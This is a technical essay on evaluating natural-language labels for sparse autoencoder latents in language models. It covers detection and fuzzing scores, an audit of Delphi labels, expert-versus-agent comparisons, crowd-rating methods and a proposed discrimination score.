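Independent labels written in people's own words appear to be scarce for sparse latents. Hernandez and colleagues collected about 60,000 descriptions of neurons in image networks. Liu and colleagues had researchers rate proposed labels, and Guo and colleagues had students choose from five categories. Jin and colleagues' annotators wrote their own labels, three for each of 30 latents, but the paper compares their predictions only with the model's. If the team still has those 90 labels, a judge could apply them to new texts chosen to separate the three labels for each latent.

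A new study could also measure how much of the agreement comes from shared examples. For each of 50 latents, researchers would draw two separate samples of firing texts, from different corpora where possible. Two interpreters would label the latent using the first sample, and two others would label it using the second. At five minutes per label, the 200 labels would take about 17 hours. A judge would apply all four labels for each latent to the same set of texts, most of them hard negatives or texts that fit only some of the labels.

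If interpreters who see different samples agree about as often as interpreters who see the same sample, the choice of examples probably has little influence on the labels. If they agree much less often, part of the agreement between interpreters who see the same sample is due to the shared examples. If even interpreters who see the same sample often disagree, the table of disputed texts can help show whether the disagreement comes from the interpreters or the latents.

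## Scoring a hand-written label

When people disagree about a label, they can compare the candidates with an automated score. A language model judge reads each label and predicts where the latent fires, and the label that leads to more correct predictions wins. The score also depends on which texts are in the test and how well the judge applies the label, so it may not settle the disagreement.

### Detection and fuzzing

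Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced two scores that test how well a label distinguishes texts where a latent fires from texts where it doesn't. In detection, the judge reads a label and five short texts, and marks each text 1 if it expects the latent to fire anywhere in it and 0 if not. The score is the share of correct answers. Paulo and colleagues typically tested a label on 100 texts where the latent didn't fire and 100 where it did, with ten from each tenth of the latent's firings ranked by strength, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

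In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the latent really fires on those tokens. In a sample exercise for the judge, the label is about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. A text with "tight end" highlighted counts as correct, and a text about coaches with "about" and "men" highlighted counts as incorrect.

The two scores can differ sharply. One machine-written label for a latent in Gemma 2 9B describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. The latent fires on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". The label scored 90 percent on fuzzing and 43 percent on detection. In fuzzing, the judge could see that the label fitted when "is" was highlighted, and wrong highlights probably seldom fall on a linking verb. In detection, the judge rejected some texts that make the latent fire and accepted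 others that contain linking verbs but don't make it fire.

Detection could show that this label was too broad because linking verbs are so common. Most over-broad labels fit far fewer texts, which is why the one in an earlier example could be right about 97 percent of the time.

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with people's ratings of how well 81 labels described about 700 texts. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. The top rating meant that the label described the firing tokens, so the ratings probably measure recall more than precision.

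### An audit of fifty labels

In a 2026 forum post, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for writing and scoring labels. They read the labels that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had written for the first 50 latents in a dictionary of about 16,000 for Gemma 2 2B. To pass, a label had to cover most of the latent's firings, take no more than two short sentences, hold up against edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on Gemma's output.

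Nineteen labels (38 percent) failed.

| Reason for failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sensitivity (too broad or too narrow) | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the latent is mainly about the output | 7 | A latent that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a latent that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
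| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words about days and times, for a latent about times in event announcements |

"Sensitivity" here is a property of the label, whereas Tian and colleagues use the word for a property of the latent.

With only 50 latents in the sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 52 percent. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. A label can omit a latent's effect on the output, or run to 89 words, and still accurately predict when the latent fires. Only nine labels (18 percent of the sample) clearly have a problem with precision or recall, because they were factually wrong, too broad or too narrow.

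### Experts at 58 percent

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent, a language model that could write test sentences, look at weak firings, steer the model being studied and revise its label. They compared its labels for 27 latents with Delphi's and with labels by interpretability researchers, who used Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the labels.

| Score | Experts' labels | Agent's labels | Delphi's labels |
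|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Latents with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The embedding score uses a small model to turn the label and each text into a list of numbers. The score measures how often a text where the feature fires is closer to the label than a text where it doesn't.

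The post's summary gives the result as 58 percent for the experts, 82 for the agent and 84 for Delphi. This makes the experts look worse than they should, because 58 is their detection score while 82 and 84 are averages of all three scores. The experts averaged 67.6 percent, 14 points below the agent and 16 below Delphi. On detection alone, they trailed by 23 and 27 points.

On the embedding score, the experts were less than two points behind. That score only ranks the texts, so no judge has to decide where a label stops applying. The experts' labels may therefore have described the right kind of text, while the judge was wrong about where they stopped applying. The evidence for this is weak, though, because embedding scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with people's ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues.

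### Wrong labels or a poor judge

The experts may have written worse labels, or the judge may have misapplied good ones, and for one latent there is enough information to tell which. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent on detection. The expert wrote that the latent fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and that label scored 59 percent.

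Every text that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's. If a judge applied both labels correctly, its predictions could differ only on texts that contain "thus far" or "to date" but not "so far". The expert's label could then score 38.5 points lower only if the latent were silent on such texts and they made up at least 38.5 percent of the test. In a test with 100 firing and 100 silent texts, 77 of the silent texts would have to be of this kind. Random texts contain these phrases far less often, so the judge must have misapplied the expert's label.

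A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let $a$ be the share of texts on which a label makes the right prediction when applied correctly, and $j$ the share on which the judge applies it correctly. If the two kinds of mistake are independent,

$$\text{score} = a\,j + (1-a)(1-j)$$

The second term counts the cases where the judge misapplies a wrong label and so gets the right answer. With $a = 0.975$ and a score of 0.59, $j$ is about 0.59, so the judge applied the expert's label only slightly better than chance. A score alone can't settle whether the label or the judge is at fault, because a score of 0.58 could come from a perfect judge with a poor label ($a = 0.58$, $j = 1$) or from a poor judge with a perfect label ($a = 1$, $j = 0.58$).

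None of this proves that "thus far" and "to date" belong in the label. To find out, an interpreter would have to type in sentences that contain them. Adding them can't change the score much, since "so far" alone was already right on all but 2.5 percent of the texts.

A different explanation fits the low score of the expert's label for the latent that anticipates words related to applications. The label described this effect and scored 55 percent on detection, while Delphi's described the input and scored 85.5 percent. Detection tests whether a label predicts when the latent fires, so a label that describes the latent's effect needs a different test. Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring, which changes the latent's activation while the model writes and has a judge check whether the label suits the resulting text better than ordinary output.

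For a third latent, it's hard to say whether the expert or the judge was right. The expert's label, which was about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5 percent on detection and 26.5 percent on fuzzing. If the latent fired on half the texts, a judge who was guessing would score about 50 percent. A score of 30.5 percent would mean that the judge thought the label fitted texts where the latent didn't fire much more often than texts where it did. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the label was accurate when they tested it by hand, but a label that misleads a reader so badly at least needs rewording.

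Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that careful labels score badly because of their qualifications. The experts tried to account for weak firings, which make up over 98 percent of all firings and look much noisier than strong ones. The judge struggled to apply the resulting detailed labels. The "so far" case supports this, as does the sample detection exercise published by Paulo and colleagues, which uses the same football label as their fuzzing exercise. It counts a text about a tackle and a guard as a fit but not a text about a defensive end, although none of these positions is the tight end. A judge could hardly learn from this how to treat a label containing "specifically".

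The other reason to think the experts' labels were better is Parkhamchuk and Payne's own judgment, which is not independent evidence. The experts wrote their labels to meet five criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne had chosen and then used to judge the labels.

Hand-written labels can score about as well as a model's. Paulo and colleagues had people label 100 latents, and the median scores were 74 percent for detection and 75 percent for fuzzing. Labels by Llama 3.1 70B scored 74 and 76 percent. The comparison with the experts is loose because the latents and the judge were different, but it suggests that the experts' scores depended more on how they wrote their labels than on the fact that people wrote them.

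Parkhamchuk and Payne also take the experts' low scores as weak evidence that many latents have no clean description and that no method can therefore score much higher than Delphi. But such a ceiling can't explain why one method scores far below the others. On the five easiest latents, where a single token accounts for at least half of the total activation, Delphi averaged 89.5 percent and the experts averaged 70.0 percent.

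Other agents have also done better than standard labelling. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports 7.7 percent higher prediction accuracy on hard-to-interpret latents, and *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports improvements for Gemma 2 models. These results make a general ceiling less likely. They don't rule out a ceiling for the 27 latents, because the studies may have used different latents and tests.

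An interpreter can make a qualified label easier to score by stating it as a plain rule. The label "the phrases 'so far', 'thus far' and 'to date'" makes the same predictions about whole texts as the expert's label and is much easier to apply. Details about which token the latent fires on can go in a note. Rewording a label just to raise its score is risky. On one latent, the agent tried 45 rewordings in a row for a gain of 2 percent and did no further investigation. Anyone who uses scores to choose between wordings should measure the final label on fresh texts.

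### Tests with people

In Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, people look for the one text among five that does not activate the latent. Because the test uses no label, it can help to tell a bad label from a bad latent. In the version published at ICLR 2026, the two researchers themselves were right 64 percent of the time on 105 latents.

People's accuracy on a latent correlated at 0.77 with the fuzzing score of its machine-written label, but at only 0.48 with the detection score. Each latent's accuracy came from only 10 to 20 questions, so it is uncertain by about 12 points either way. This noise lowers both correlations, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. Detection scores evidently depend on much more than whether people can see what a latent's examples have in common.

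The test would be a useful addition to the comparison by Parkhamchuk and Payne. If people could pick out a latent's silent text nine times out of ten while every label for it scored 60 percent, the latent would have a recognisable pattern, and the problem would be the labels or the judge. If people did no better than chance, the problem would probably be the latent itself.

Another way to score a label is to have people apply it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this with machine-written labels for ordinary neurons in image networks. Earlier crowd studies mostly asked whether a label matched the images that activated a neuron most strongly, which measures only recall. Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimated the correlation between a neuron's activation and whether an image fits the label, across a whole collection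 of images. An over-broad label lowers this correlation because many images fit the label without activating the neuron.

This takes far more ratings. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people rate every image would cost about $600 for a single label. Rating mistakes are also a serious problem when few images fit the label. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", crowdworkers were wrong about 13 percent of the time. If 10 images in 1,000 fit a label, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others.

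To correct for this, Oikarinen and colleagues combine ratings using Bayes' rule. If 1 percent of images fit and each worker errs independently 13 percent of the time, the chance that an image fits after $n$ workers have all said yes is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.87^n}{0.01 \times 0.87^n + 0.99 \times 0.13^n}$$

This is 6 percent after one yes, 31 percent after two and 75 percent after three. These figures would be too high for an ambiguous label, because workers who misread it in the same way would make the same mistakes.

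Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues save more work by choosing images whose ratings are likely to be informative, such as those that activate the neuron and that a model that takes little compute to run expects to fit the label. They then weight the ratings to correct the bias this introduces. An image that is ten times as likely to appear as under random sampling counts a tenth as much. In the final version of *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), they report that choosing images this way cuts the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and that combining ratings cuts the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together, these reduce the total number of ratings by a factor of about 40.

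Someone checking a latent's label could use the same method with texts. A model that takes little compute would find texts that seem to fit the label, people would judge whether they do, and weighting their answers would give a fair estimate of the label's precision. In the 2025 version of the study, labels that combine several concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", did best overall, so a label with several parts can score well under a suitable test.

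Experts can also apply short labels accurately, at least when the labels are good and the texts are easy. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained sparse autoencoders for a medical search system, where each latent responds to a whole passage or query instead of a token. Five medical experts read machine-written descriptions of 30 latents and predicted whether each one would fire on a given passage. They answered on a four-point scale, and their average answer was right for 27 of the 30 passages. In all three errors, the latent fired when the experts expected it not to.

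Bouchacourt and Brison drew these 30 latents at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result is weak evidence about a typical latent. Their firing passages were those where the latent was among the 20 strongest, which left out weaker firings, and their silent passages didn't have to resemble the description. The experts made no mistakes on the 15 silent passages, but few of these would have fitted even an over-broad description. With only 30 passages, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 74 to 97 percent.

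The language model used as the judge for the automated scores was much less likely to predict firing. It gave a probability of 0.1 or less in 76 percent of its answers, although half of the test texts were meant to be ones on which the latent fired. Its probabilities still tended to be higher where the latent fired more strongly. Such a judge can rank texts usefully but still get many yes-or-no answers wrong. This is one possible reason the experts' labels in the 27-latent comparison had good embedding scores but poor detection scores.

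The obvious next step for that comparison is to have people apply the three sets of labels. With 20 texts for each of the 27 latents, this would take 1,620 judgements, or about four and a half hours at ten seconds each. A different person should judge each of a latent's three labels, without knowing who wrote it. The texts should include some on which the latent fires weakly and some hard negatives, especially texts on which the labels disagree.

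### Telling a latent from its neighbours

These scores all measure how well a label fits one latent, so several latents can have the same label and all score well. McCann, who found the label "plural nouns" on 101 latents, proposes a discrimination score to test whether a label distinguishes a latent from similar ones.

The first step is to find the latents whose firings overlap most with those of the latent being labelled. If $F$ and $G$ are the sets of texts on which two latents fire, their overlap is

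$$\frac{\lvert F \cap G\rvert}{\lvert F \cup G\rvert}$$

For each of the $k$ closest neighbours, a script then draws pairs of texts. In each pair, only the labelled latent fires on one text, $t^+$, and only the neighbour fires on the other, $t^-$. The judge reads the label and estimates the probability $J$ that the labelled latent fires on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which it gives $t^+$ the higher probability, averaged over the neighbours:

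$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g=1}^{k} P\big(J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big)$$

Suppose the invented subway latent has a neighbour that fires on accounts of late trains, both subway and long-distance. A judge might typically have to choose between a text about a subway closed by a flood and one about an express train that arrived late. Both texts fit the label "public transport", so a judge given that label would be right about half the time. Given "subway delays", it would nearly always choose the subway text. A detection test that used random texts on which the latent doesn't fire could give both labels almost the same score.

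The formula counts a tie as a failure. If a judge gives both texts a probability of 0.9, the label scores 0 on that pair, although McCann expects a label that fits both latents equally well to score about 0.5. Counting a tie as half a success would fix this.

Choosing neighbours by overlap can also miss relevant latents. In the earlier example of a mathematics latent that doesn't fire on algebra, the mathematics and algebra latents never fire on the same text, so they have zero overlap and the algebra latent would not be chosen as a neighbour. The label "mathematics" could then get a high score despite being too broad. Choosing neighbours by the similarity of their directions would help, since these two directions are only 45 degrees apart. McCann notes that the choice of neighbours affects the score, and expects different choices to rank labels in roughly the same order, but hasn't checked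 this.

McCann estimates that the score, with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. An alternative that takes less compute divides a label's detection score by the number of latents that share the label. But this penalises an accurate label when other latents share it, and changing "plural nouns" to "nouns in the plural" would avoid the penalty without making the label any more specific.

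McCann's paper defines the discrimination score but does not try it on any latents, so it offers no evidence that the score matches people's judgements or catches over-broad labels. There is evidence of the underlying problem, though. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels could not be used to tell very similar latents apart, and the test of five coffee latents suggested the same problem. An interpreter with two competing labels can apply the idea manually by collecting a few texts on which only the latent fires and a few on which only its neighbour fires, then asking a colleague to sort them using each label in turn.
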